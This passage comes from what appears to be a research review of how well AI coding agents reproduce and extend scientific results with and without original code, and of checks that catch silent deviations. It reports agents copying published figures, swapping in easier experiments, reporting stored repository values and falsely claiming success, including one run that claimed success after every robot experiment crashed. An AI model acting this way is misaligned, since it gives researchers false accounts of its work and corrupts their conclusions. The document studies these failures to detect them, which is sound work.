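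Without the code, the agent wrote better plans, apparently because it spent more time exploring the data. But it interpreted its results less well, and its final verdicts agreed less often with those of the human teams. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to the agent having to get new code running while keeping it faithful to the original method. Their discussion gives the direction of these differences but not their size. In the main experiment, GPT-5 had the code and agreed with the human teams on 30 of the 39 claims.

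This is evidence that existing code leads to fewer wrong conclusions, but it is weaker evidence about silent deviations. A verdict is a yes or no, so an agent could leave out a control variable, get a somewhat different effect and still reach the right verdict. The comparison also covers only one model, and GPT-4o graded the plans and interpretations. On a sample of checkpoints, its scores correlated at 0.66 with human graders' scores. The agent without code also didn't start entirely from nothing, because it still had the original paper and its results.

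Kim and colleagues removed different numbers of functions from the same four machine learning repositories, and pass rates fell steeply as they removed more. Part of the drop comes from the scoring, because an agent had to match about 6 experiments on average when one function was missing and nearly 12 when five were.

The design also rules out the errors most specific to scaffolds. The researchers removed only functions whose absence caused an error, and each one raised an error until the agent rewrote it, so the experiment could not default to an old version. The study shows that more code helps agents get the right result, but it cannot show how often a change fails unnoticed because the existing code still runs.

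In *ReproBAIT* (2026), agents rebuild biological AI tools from either the abstract or the full paper, and the researchers run the developers' own training code for comparison. No agent starts from that code, so the comparison measures how much a detailed paper helps and how far agents fall short of the original, but not the effect of starting from existing code.

### Social science results with and without the code

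Two studies from 2026 come close to a direct comparison. Alizadeh and colleagues gave agents the original data and code, while Kohler and colleagues gave them the data and a description of the method. Both tested Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, as well as GPT-5.3-Codex.

| | Code supplied (Alizadeh and colleagues) | No code supplied (Kohler and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 54 | 48 |
| Agent's main job | Run the original code and repair it where necessary | Write a new Python script for each table |
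| What the researchers scored | 221 tasks | 14,214 table cells |
| Best agent | Claude Code with Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 in OpenCode |
| Best agent's result | 93.4% of tasks correct | Over 80% of regression coefficients within 1.96 standard errors of the original |

Nearly all of Alizadeh and colleagues' tasks had results that people had already reproduced exactly. Claude Code got every task right for 78.0% of papers. It always returned an answer, but the answer was wrong on 6.6% of tasks. Codex got 62.1% of tasks right, gave a wrong answer on 20% and failed to finish 17.8%. Agents can therefore finish with the wrong result even when they start from working code.

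Kohler and colleagues took more precautions against copying. A language model first extracted the method from each paper and blanked out the numbers in its tables. The agent then worked from the description, the blank tables and the data, without seeing the paper or its code. In early versions of the study, agents that could see the results often copied them. An agent that starts without code but has the paper can therefore report a number that matches the paper's without running any analysis.

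The best three agents on this measure got the sign of a coefficient right about 85% to 91% of the time, which is good given that the original analysis packages averaged 5,599 lines of code. The difference between the 80% and the 93.4% does not show that code adds about 13 points.

The two studies use different standards of success. For a published coefficient of 0.50 with a standard error of 0.10, the measure in the table counts any estimate between about 0.30 and 0.70 as close. An agent could drop the wrong rows or omit a control variable and still land in that range, but its answer would probably be wrong in a benchmark that expects the original number. Kohler and colleagues also assign letter grades, and an A requires a number to be within 2% of the original. The papers, tasks and best agents differ as well, so the gap between 93.4% and 80% could understate or overstate the benefit of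 code.

### Machine learning papers from scratch

In PaperBench, a benchmark released in 2025, agents have to reproduce 20 machine learning papers from ICML 2024 without the papers' code, including running the experiments. A language model grades each attempt against a detailed checklist developed with the papers' researchers. Alizadeh and colleagues cite a score of 27% for the best agent, compared with 41% for human experts.

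Later systems score far higher on a version called Code-Dev, which grades only the code and does not require agents to reproduce the results. Hu and colleagues' system, ReproAgent, averaged 73.7 out of 100 with Claude Sonnet 4.5, slightly ahead of DeepCode at 73.5. The rise from 27 to 73.7 reflects both real progress and an easier test. A repository could earn most of the Code-Dev points and still give the wrong final number because of one bad setting.

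ReproAgent also draws on existing code, searching related repositories, including ones the paper cites, for formulas, file layouts and conventions to reuse. It cannot use the official repository. Hu and colleagues included this search because papers often leave details, such as a "standard" way of preparing data, to earlier work. Tests without the retrieved material suggest that it helps. A scaffold supplies the same kind of information more directly, since its code is the version the researchers used.

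*Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers* (Hans and Bilionis, 2026) reports the highest success rate. Its agents could not use the original code, yet all 12 runs on four papers succeeded, matching all 158 targets. A target is a claim from the paper that the agent has to reproduce, such as a number, a learned equation or the shape of a curve.

The agents chose the targets and the rule for accepting each one, so this result does not rule out deviations. In repeated runs on the same paper, the agents divided it into different targets and used different kinds of rules, and some runs came closer to the published numbers than others. Three of the four papers are also from 2016 and 2017 and describe widely used methods, so code for them was probably in the models' training data.

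In Hans and Bilionis's study, agents given an ordinary prompt sometimes counted figures copied from the paper as their own results, or produced a figure that resembled the original without implementing the method. The study therefore required a record of the run that produced each target, and used file fingerprints to detect copied images. These deviations can occur without any starting code if the agent has a paper that shows the expected answer.

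### One benchmark that includes both

Salunkhe and colleagues applied the same grading to machine learning papers with and without released code. In their benchmark, RECLAIM, each agent must reproduce one result from each of 100 NeurIPS 2025 papers, using whatever the original researchers released. One task, for example, is to reach 79.42% accuracy on a set of satellite images. A result like this counts as reproduced if it is within 5% of the published value, unless the paper states its own margin.

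Claude Sonnet 5 graded each run by tracing the reported number back to the commands that produced it. Its judgements of which runs succeeded broadly matched those of human graders, with an F1 score of 0.82 out of 1 (F1 accounts for both missed successes and false ones).

| What the researchers released | Best agent's reproduction rate | Average of four agents |
|---|---|---|
| Code, data and trained weights | 41% | 23% |
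| Code and data, but no weights | 27% | 22% |
| Data, but no code | 15% | 10% |

Agents were about twice as likely to succeed when they had code. Also having the trained weights made little difference on average, although it seems to have helped the strongest agent, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The benchmark left out Claude, GPT and Gemini models because of cost, so today's best agents would probably score higher in every row.

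Salunkhe and colleagues also labelled the main outcome of each run, which lets readers compare the 268 runs on papers with code to the 132 on papers without it.

| Main outcome | With released code | Without released code |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduced the result | 59 (22%) | 13 (10%) |
| Ran the right experiment, but the result was outside the margin | 61 (23%) | 15 (11%) |
| Wrote its own version of the method and did not check it | 25 (9%) | 38 (29%) |
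| Ran a different experiment | 22 (8%) | 24 (18%) |
| Used the wrong model, dataset or data split | 27 (10%) | 11 (8%) |
| Reported a number that came with the repository | 9 (3%) | 0 |
| Produced no usable number, or has no label | 65 (24%) | 31 (23%) |

The four kinds of error in the middle of the table, from unchecked methods to borrowed numbers, are the closest available measure of how often agents deviated from the requested experiment. They account for 31% of the runs with code and 55% of the runs without it, which is the best evidence that existing code makes deviations rarer.

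The types of error also changed. Without code, agents were more likely to write an unchecked version of the method or switch to an easier experiment. One agent had to test a particular way of finding circuits, the parts of a language model responsible for a behaviour. It used a different method because that one was "the cleanest to implement", and reported the number from that method.

Agents given code made such substitutions less often, but they used the wrong model or dataset about as often as agents without it. A repository may contain several trained models, and the documentation may describe one that the paper did not use. For seven papers, the released model description or configuration file gave a different setting from the paper. Stronger agents did not make this type of error less often. In the nine runs where agents reported a number from the repository, they had run the right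 experiment, missed the target, and then found a stored value that matched it.

These figures have serious limitations because they compare different papers, and the ones without code involve larger experiments. Salunkhe and colleagues estimated that those experiments would take an average of about 19 hours per paper on an H100 GPU, compared with about 4 hours for papers with code and weights. Scores fell as experiments got larger, so size may explain part of the gap. Researchers who do not release code may also describe their methods less carefully. Models may have seen some of the released code during training, which would exaggerate its benefit.

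The grading scale also depends partly on whether code exists. An honest run of the original researchers' code that lands just outside the margin can score 7 out of 10. When no evaluation code exists, an agent scores 5 if it rebuilds the evaluation in good faith, discloses its result and misses the target. This is a sensible way to grade effort and evidence, but a difference in average scores then partly reflects the scale. Reproduction rates are safer to compare, since only scores of at least 8 count as successes.

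### Why the scores cannot be subtracted

The machine learning benchmarks disagree about what a percentage means.

| Test | Code available to the agent | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| PaperBench | None from the original researchers | Average share of a detailed checklist completed |
| PaperBench Code-Dev | None from the original researchers, but related code in some systems | Average share of the coding items completed |
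| Hans and Bilionis | None from the original researchers | Share of the agent's own targets that met the agent's own rules |
| RECLAIM | Whatever the original researchers released | Share of papers with one chosen result reproduced |

We can't conclude from PaperBench's 27% and RECLAIM's 41% that having code adds 14 points, or from the 73.7 on Code-Dev that agents do better without it, because the benchmarks score different things. An agent that completed a quarter of the work on every paper would score about 25% on PaperBench but could score zero on RECLAIM, while an agent that reproduced one small result from each paper would score 100% on RECLAIM and perhaps very little on PaperBench. The models tested also span more than a year of rapid progress, which makes the scores harder to compare.

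More importantly, none of these scores measures silent deviations, because a crash, an honest report of failure and a false claim of success can all receive no credit. In RExBench, about half of the newer agents' finished runs were wrong, but no agent attempted the same extensions from scratch, so there is no comparable error rate.

### How often agents deviate and how often readers notice

As before, let *d* be the share of runs that deviate. If a reader misses a share *m* of those deviations, then *d* × *m* of all runs mislead the reader. Starting from existing code misleads the reader more often than starting from nothing only if it raises *m* by a larger factor than it lowers *d*.

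If we use the RECLAIM figures as a rough guide, *d* is 55% without existing code and 31% with it, so deviations are about 1.8 times as common without it. Starting from existing code would then mislead readers more often only if they were more than 1.8 times as likely to miss each deviation in modified code.

| Deviations missed when the agent starts from scratch | Deviations missed in a scaffold at which the two are equally bad |
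|---|---|
| 20% | 36% |
| 30% | 54% |
| 40% | 71% |
| 50% | 89% |

If readers miss more than about 56% of the deviations in from-scratch work, starting from existing code cannot produce more silent deviations, even if they miss every deviation in the resulting work. Existing code is therefore most likely to produce more silent deviations where from-scratch errors are easy to spot. These are often large errors, such as one that leaves a classifier performing no better than chance. Where from-scratch errors are subtle, readers would miss most of them anyway, so having fewer errors matters more than having ones that are easy to spot.

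No study here measures *m* directly, but agents' own reports provide some indirect evidence. In RECLAIM, agents claimed to have reproduced the result in 128 runs, but the grader confirmed only 73 reproductions, some of which the agents had not claimed. At least 63 of the claims were false, roughly a fifth of the unsuccessful runs that included a readable report. In most of the rest of those runs, the agent did not claim success, so a reader would have known that something had gone wrong. Salunkhe and colleagues do not say whether false claims were more common with released code.

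This probably underestimates how often readers would miss an error in a new experiment. In RECLAIM, both the agent and the reader know the number the agent has to reach. One agent that rebuilt a method from scratch scored 54.21% with its version of the paper's baseline, where the paper reports 61.4%. The agent kept building on that version, but anyone comparing the two numbers could see that something was wrong. Nobody knows the correct result of a new extension in advance. Readers can still compare a from-scratch baseline with the published one, but when the agent starts from a scaffold, the baseline will usually match even if the new component does nothing.

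A mismatch with the paper does not prove an error, either. In 61 of the RECLAIM runs with released code, the agent ran the right experiment and still missed the published result. The researchers could not tell whether small mistakes, random variation or different hardware caused this. If a from-scratch baseline falls a few points short, a reader may blame the same causes and miss a real deviation. Asking the agent to get closer to the published number may only encourage the search for matching settings that Alizadeh and colleagues warned about.

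## Which checks does an existing codebase make possible?

A working baseline can hide a mistake, but a researcher can also test a patch against it. The old and new code differ only by the patch, so any difference in their results beyond random variation must come from the patch. Code written from scratch has no earlier version, so a researcher can compare its results only with the paper's numbers.

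### Running the baseline before any edit

Before changing the scaffold, the researcher or the agent can run it and save the score, the random seed, the log and the prediction for each test message. For the message classifier, the unmodified scaffold scores 80.0%. If the paper reports 84%, the researcher knows that the agent's patch did not cause the gap.

Some agent systems already reproduce the baseline before they change the code. *Applying an Agentic Coding Tool for Improving Published Algorithm Implementations* (2026) describes a prompt that makes Claude Code reproduce a paper's baseline before trying to improve the method, partly to reveal where the code's output differs from the published results. *AblateCell* (2026) describes an agent that reproduces the baseline of repositories that predict how cells respond to interventions, then runs ablations, which are experiments that remove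 one component to measure its contribution.

To get the baseline running, AblateCell's coding agent repairs missing imports, wrong file paths and mismatched data formats. A researcher should save the repaired code as a separate version. Otherwise the repairs and the requested change end up in one patch, and nobody can test them separately.

A baseline can run and still give the wrong number. *From Prose to Properties* (He, Liu and Chen, 2026) describes ARATest, a library that turns a paper's claims into executable tests. Its agent first reruns the released code at the original settings and stops if it does not reproduce the reported value. The researchers screened the code for their main tests in a similar way, and only two of six candidates passed. The others missed the accepted range, needed unavailable hardware, ran too long or lacked a licence. Researchers who require a baseline to reproduce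 the reported value may therefore have to exclude much published code.

### Switching the new option off

If the agent adds the weighted loss as an option, the researcher can run the patched code with the option off. Accuracy should return to 80.0% if the patch changed only the loss. It would be 81.0% if the agent also changed the learning rate, or 78.0% if it removed the duplicate test messages. The 78.0% result is the fair comparison that nobody ran in the original example.

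With a fixed seed and repeatable arithmetic, the results should match exactly. Comparing the 1,000 individual predictions is better than comparing the total number correct, because two different models can each get 800 messages right.

A full extra run can take hours. The reference solution for RExBench's COGS task, for example, takes about five. Comparing the loss over the first few training steps is much faster. The loss on the first batch depends on the data order, the text processing and the batch size, and the loss on the second also depends on the learning rate. This comparison doesn't test the evaluation code, but the researcher can do that by using the code to score the saved baseline model.

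If results vary between runs, small changes are hard to detect. Suppose the standard deviation is 0.3 points, as before, and an unrequested edit shifts accuracy by 0.2 points. With *n* runs of each version, the standard error of the difference is 0.3 × √(2/*n*). It takes 18 runs of each version to reduce this to 0.1 points, half the size of the shift.

A check with a loose tolerance can also miss errors. He et al. altered 24 published results so that each contradicted a claim in its paper, then tested their checker at different tolerances. It caught all 24 at a tolerance of 0.005, 12 at 0.01, and only six at 0.02 and above. It raised no false alarms at any setting, but it was checking printed numbers, which do not vary from run to run. A check on noisy training runs would raise false alarms if the tolerance were too tight.

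The off-switch run cannot detect two kinds of error. If the agent's code changes the learning rate only when the weighted loss is on, the run still gives the expected 80.0%. It also gives 80.0% if the patch does nothing.

### Testing that the right quantity changes

To catch a patch that does nothing, the researcher needs a case small enough to work out by hand. For example, two messages with losses of 0.2 and 1.0 have an ordinary mean of 0.6. If their classes have weights of 1 and 3, the weighted mean is (1 × 0.2 + 3 × 1.0) / (1 + 3) = 0.8. A correct patch must therefore change the loss from 0.6 to 0.8, and other results point to particular mistakes.

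| Loss on the two messages | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | The weighting works |
| 0.6 | The old loss is still in use, or both weights are 1 |
| 0.4 | The weights are attached to the wrong classes |
| 1.6 | The code divides by the number of messages instead of the total weight |

The last result may not be a mistake. With the weighting formula used earlier, the weights of all the training messages add up to the number of messages, so dividing by either total gives the same loss over the full training set. The two losses differ within a small batch, where PyTorch's built-in weighted loss divides by the total weight. To write the test, the researcher has to decide which divisor to use, which the request left open.

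The two losses must differ. If both were 0.6, the correct weighting, the swapped weights and the old loss would all give 0.6.

A test that calls the new function directly will pass even if the training script never uses that function. The test should instead load the real configuration file and read the loss that the training script computes. In the earlier example, where the configuration loader silently dropped the "loss" setting, this test would give 0.6 and expose the problem in seconds.

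A test that supplies the weights by hand skips the code that counts the classes, so it would miss a fallback that sets both weights to 1. Logging the weights during the real run would reveal the fallback, because they should be about 0.56 and 5.

The same kind of test would probably have caught both no-effect edits that RExBench (Edwards et al.) describes. For one edit, comparing a single sentence's parse tree before and after would have shown no change, without a four-hour run. For the other, measuring the complexity of a function with no branches would have returned 0.0 instead of the expected 1.

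An agent that writes code from scratch can do this arithmetic too. An existing codebase adds a trusted starting value, the 0.6 from code that already worked. If an agent writes both losses itself, they can share a bug.

If weighting truly adds only 0.2 points, the accuracy of a single run will not show whether the agent failed to connect the new loss or weighting barely helps. A loss of 0.8 on the two messages shows that the new loss is connected, at least on the path this test covers.

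### Tests of real research code

He and colleagues used similar controls on published code, including MMD-FUSE, a statistical method that tests whether two sets of data come from the same source. When the sources differed, it detected the difference in about 21% of trials. As a control, the agent shuffled the data between the two sets, which should make detections rare. The researchers required the rate to fall by at least five percentage points and to 10% or less, and it fell to 7.5%. If it had stayed near 21%, they would have known that the shuffle had not taken effect.

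The tests also changed the random seed or the order of the data. Four of the six tests supported the claims, and the other two were inconclusive. One seed gave a detection rate of 23.5%, just outside the accepted range of 13% to 23%. The claim concerned the average over seeds, which was within that range, so checking each seed separately would have raised a false alarm.

The controls worked as intended, but the researchers did not plant a no-effect edit in these runs, so there is no detection rate to report. In a later campaign, in which agents ran without human review, only seven of 60 scheduled runs returned complete reports. In three of the four batches that supported the MMD-FUSE claim, the agent had reused a seed or data order from the existing evidence, so those runs could hardly have contradicted it.

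### Reviewing the patch

The researcher can also check which part of the request each changed line in the patch serves. The weighted loss needs a function, a call to it and perhaps a line in the configuration file. A new learning rate serves no part of the request. The table shows how this review complements the other checks.

| Fault in the classifier experiment | Run with option off (should be 80.0%) | Two-message loss (should be 0.8) | Patch review |
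|---|---|---|---|
| The configuration loader drops the new setting | 80.0%, missed | 0.6, caught | Probably missed, because the loader is not in the patch |
| An error handler sets both weights to 1 | 80.0%, missed | 0.8, missed unless the run logs its weights | Handler is visible |
| New learning rate in every run | 81.0%, caught | 0.8, missed | Visible |
| New learning rate only with the weighted loss | 80.0%, missed | 0.8, missed | Visible |
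| Agent removes duplicate test messages | 78.0%, caught | 0.8, missed | Visible |
| Duplicate messages were already in the test set | 80.0%, missed | 0.8, missed | Missed |

Reviewers can miss a visible change, as RExBench's experts found. Goel and colleagues' method of removing one block of changes at a time and rerunning the tests could make review more mechanical, but it needs tests whose results depend on each block.

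No check in the table finds the duplicates that were there from the start, because the old and new versions share them. The baseline run doesn't reveal them either, and may even match the paper exactly. Finding such a flaw takes a separate test, such as counting the messages that appear in both the training and test sets.

An existing codebase can also be compared with its paper. He et al. replaced a temperature setting in MMD-FUSE's released code with the value stated in the paper, and the detection rate fell by about four percentage points over 4,000 matched pairs of trials. They had decided in advance to tolerate differences of up to five points, and because the 95% interval (3.0 to 5.3) extended past that limit, they called the result inconclusive. The code does differ from the paper, but calling the difference an error requires a judgment about how much it matters.

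### Fixing the protocol in advance

A run can also depart from the plan by leaving something out, which may not show in the patch or the output. A written plan makes the omission visible. *Beyond Execution* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea on 30 attempts to reproduce well-known machine learning methods. Before each run, a structured file called a contract fixed the datasets, baselines, metrics, expected results and computing budget. For one document-search method, the contract expected a score of 0.78 and accepted 0.73 to 0.80.

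After each run, their system checked the numbers, experimental logic and code structure. It reports that 93% of runs executed robustly, but only 13 of the 30 passed as clean. The other 17 failed at least one of these checks.

| Fault | Runs affected |
|---|---|
| Stopped before finishing the planned experiments | 16 |
| Changed the protocol without authorisation | 6 |
| Left out or replaced a core part of the method or comparison | 5 |
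| Ran at a scale or standard that undid the paper's conclusion | 4 |
| Saved results under non-standard names | 2 |

In one run, all nine simulated robot control experiments crashed, and the report claimed success based on a much simpler task. The contract exposed this because it listed the robot experiments. By contrast, one of the naming faults was a file that used "acc" instead of "accuracy", which is not really a scientific error.

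The 17 flagged runs do not give a detection rate, because Yu and colleagues planted no known faults and report no false-alarm rate. The paper also lists the document-search run as having a naming fault in one place and as clean in another.

The researchers then removed one check at a time by deleting its instructions from the agent's prompts. The average quality score was 44.2 with all checks in place, and it fell by 0.7 points without the numerical check, 1.6 without the structural check and 5.5 without the logic check. Because only the prompts changed, these drops are much better evidence of which guidance improved the agent's work than of which check caught the most faults.

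The structural check may also be weaker than the main text suggests. The main text describes comparing the function-call paths in the new code with those in a reference version, but the algorithm in the appendix only searches the main file for the required components. A weighted loss that the code defines but never calls would pass that search.

Waks and Glocker built eight pairs of study records, each with one clean version and one with a planted fault, such as unequal training budgets or a missing data split. Their checker compared each record with the approved plan. They also gave the records, without the plan, to 18 language models and told the models to abstain if they had too little information.

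The table shows their results beside those from He and colleagues' main detection test, for which the researchers altered results tables from two papers to contradict the papers' claims. ARATest checked each claim with ordinary arithmetic, while a language model judged the same evidence with or without a calculator.

| Checker | Faults caught | False alarms on clean cases |
|---|---|---|
| ARATest, on altered tables | 553 of 553 | 0 of 19 |
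| Language model, on the same tables | 342 of 553 | 0 of 19 |
| Language model with a calculator | 319 of 553 | 0 of 19 |
| Contract checker, on study records | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| 18 language models without the contract | 104 of 144 | 1 of 144 |

The perfect scores come from favourable conditions. Waks and Glocker wrote all eight faults themselves, and the checker had the approved plan and a rule designed for each fault, while the language models had neither. ARATest requires a correct specification of which numbers a claim compares, and the AI agent that wrote these specifications produced a faithful one linked to the evidence for only 54 of 243 claims.

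The language models' scores on the altered tables also understate how useful the models would be for flagging tables that contradict a claim. In 127 of its 211 misses, the model without a calculator correctly reported that the table contradicted the claim but pointed to a different contradiction from the planted one.

In the contract study, the models caught some kinds of fault far more often than others. At least 16 of the 18 models flagged each fault that left a contradiction in the record, such as unequal training budgets. Only two flagged the missing data split, and one flagged a missing results file. If a plan calls for five seeds with each loss and the agent reports four, a reader without the plan cannot tell that one is missing.

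Waks and Glocker have not tested whether agents drift from approved plans in practice. Kanke's audit, in which 43 of 412 planned experiments failed, is better evidence that they sometimes do. Nobody seems to have measured how well the baseline, off-switch and changed-quantity tests catch faults in agents' patches to research code. The closest attempt is ARATest's, which used three deliberately broken versions of one small function. ARATest caught all three, and so did both language models.

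### Which practical advice has evidence behind it

Edwards and colleagues recommend letting agents run small pieces of code and undo a bad step, but did not test this. Kim and colleagues' results only partly support small tests, because debugging sometimes replaced a crash with a wrong result. The agent needs a test with a known answer as well as a place to run it.

Edwards and colleagues also call for stricter verification, ideally built into the agent so that it does not depend on the user. In *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research*, Barnes (2026) recommends running tests with a script wherever possible, instead of prompting an agent to judge the result. Barnes also recommends breaking the code on purpose to see whether the tests fail, since a test can be hollow, like the one in SWE Atlas. In the classifier example, researchers could set both weights to 1 and confirm that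 the two-message test rejects the resulting 0.6.

Barnes also warns that an agent may change an early script after a later step has used its output, leaving the later result out of date. An agent could make the classifier's baseline score out of date in this way by editing the text-cleaning code after the baseline run. Running the off-switch test after the final edit would catch this if the edit changed the score. Barnes presents the advice as proposals based partly on personal experience, and does not measure whether it reduces errors.

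The failures in RExBench are a reason to remove silent fallbacks, although Edwards and colleagues do not list this among their recommendations. If the code that counts the classes fails, the run should stop. If a fallback is necessary, the code should count how often it is used. The failures are well documented, but no study cited here tests this remedy on research code.

Qu and colleagues found that explicit limits in the prompt worked, which gives some indirect support for limiting which files an agent may edit. Edwards and colleagues call for a targeted solution to over-editing but don't specify one.

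A limit on which files the agent may edit would still miss the changed learning rate, which is in the same configuration file as the loss setting. A limit on individual settings would catch it. Yu and colleagues' system has a rule of this kind for runs that exhaust the GPU's memory. The agent may process each batch in smaller pieces, but it may not shrink the images from 256 to 64 pixels a side. The permitted change can still affect the results if the network normalises its data using statistics from each piece. The off-switch run would show whether it did, if the researcher has a baseline from before the change.
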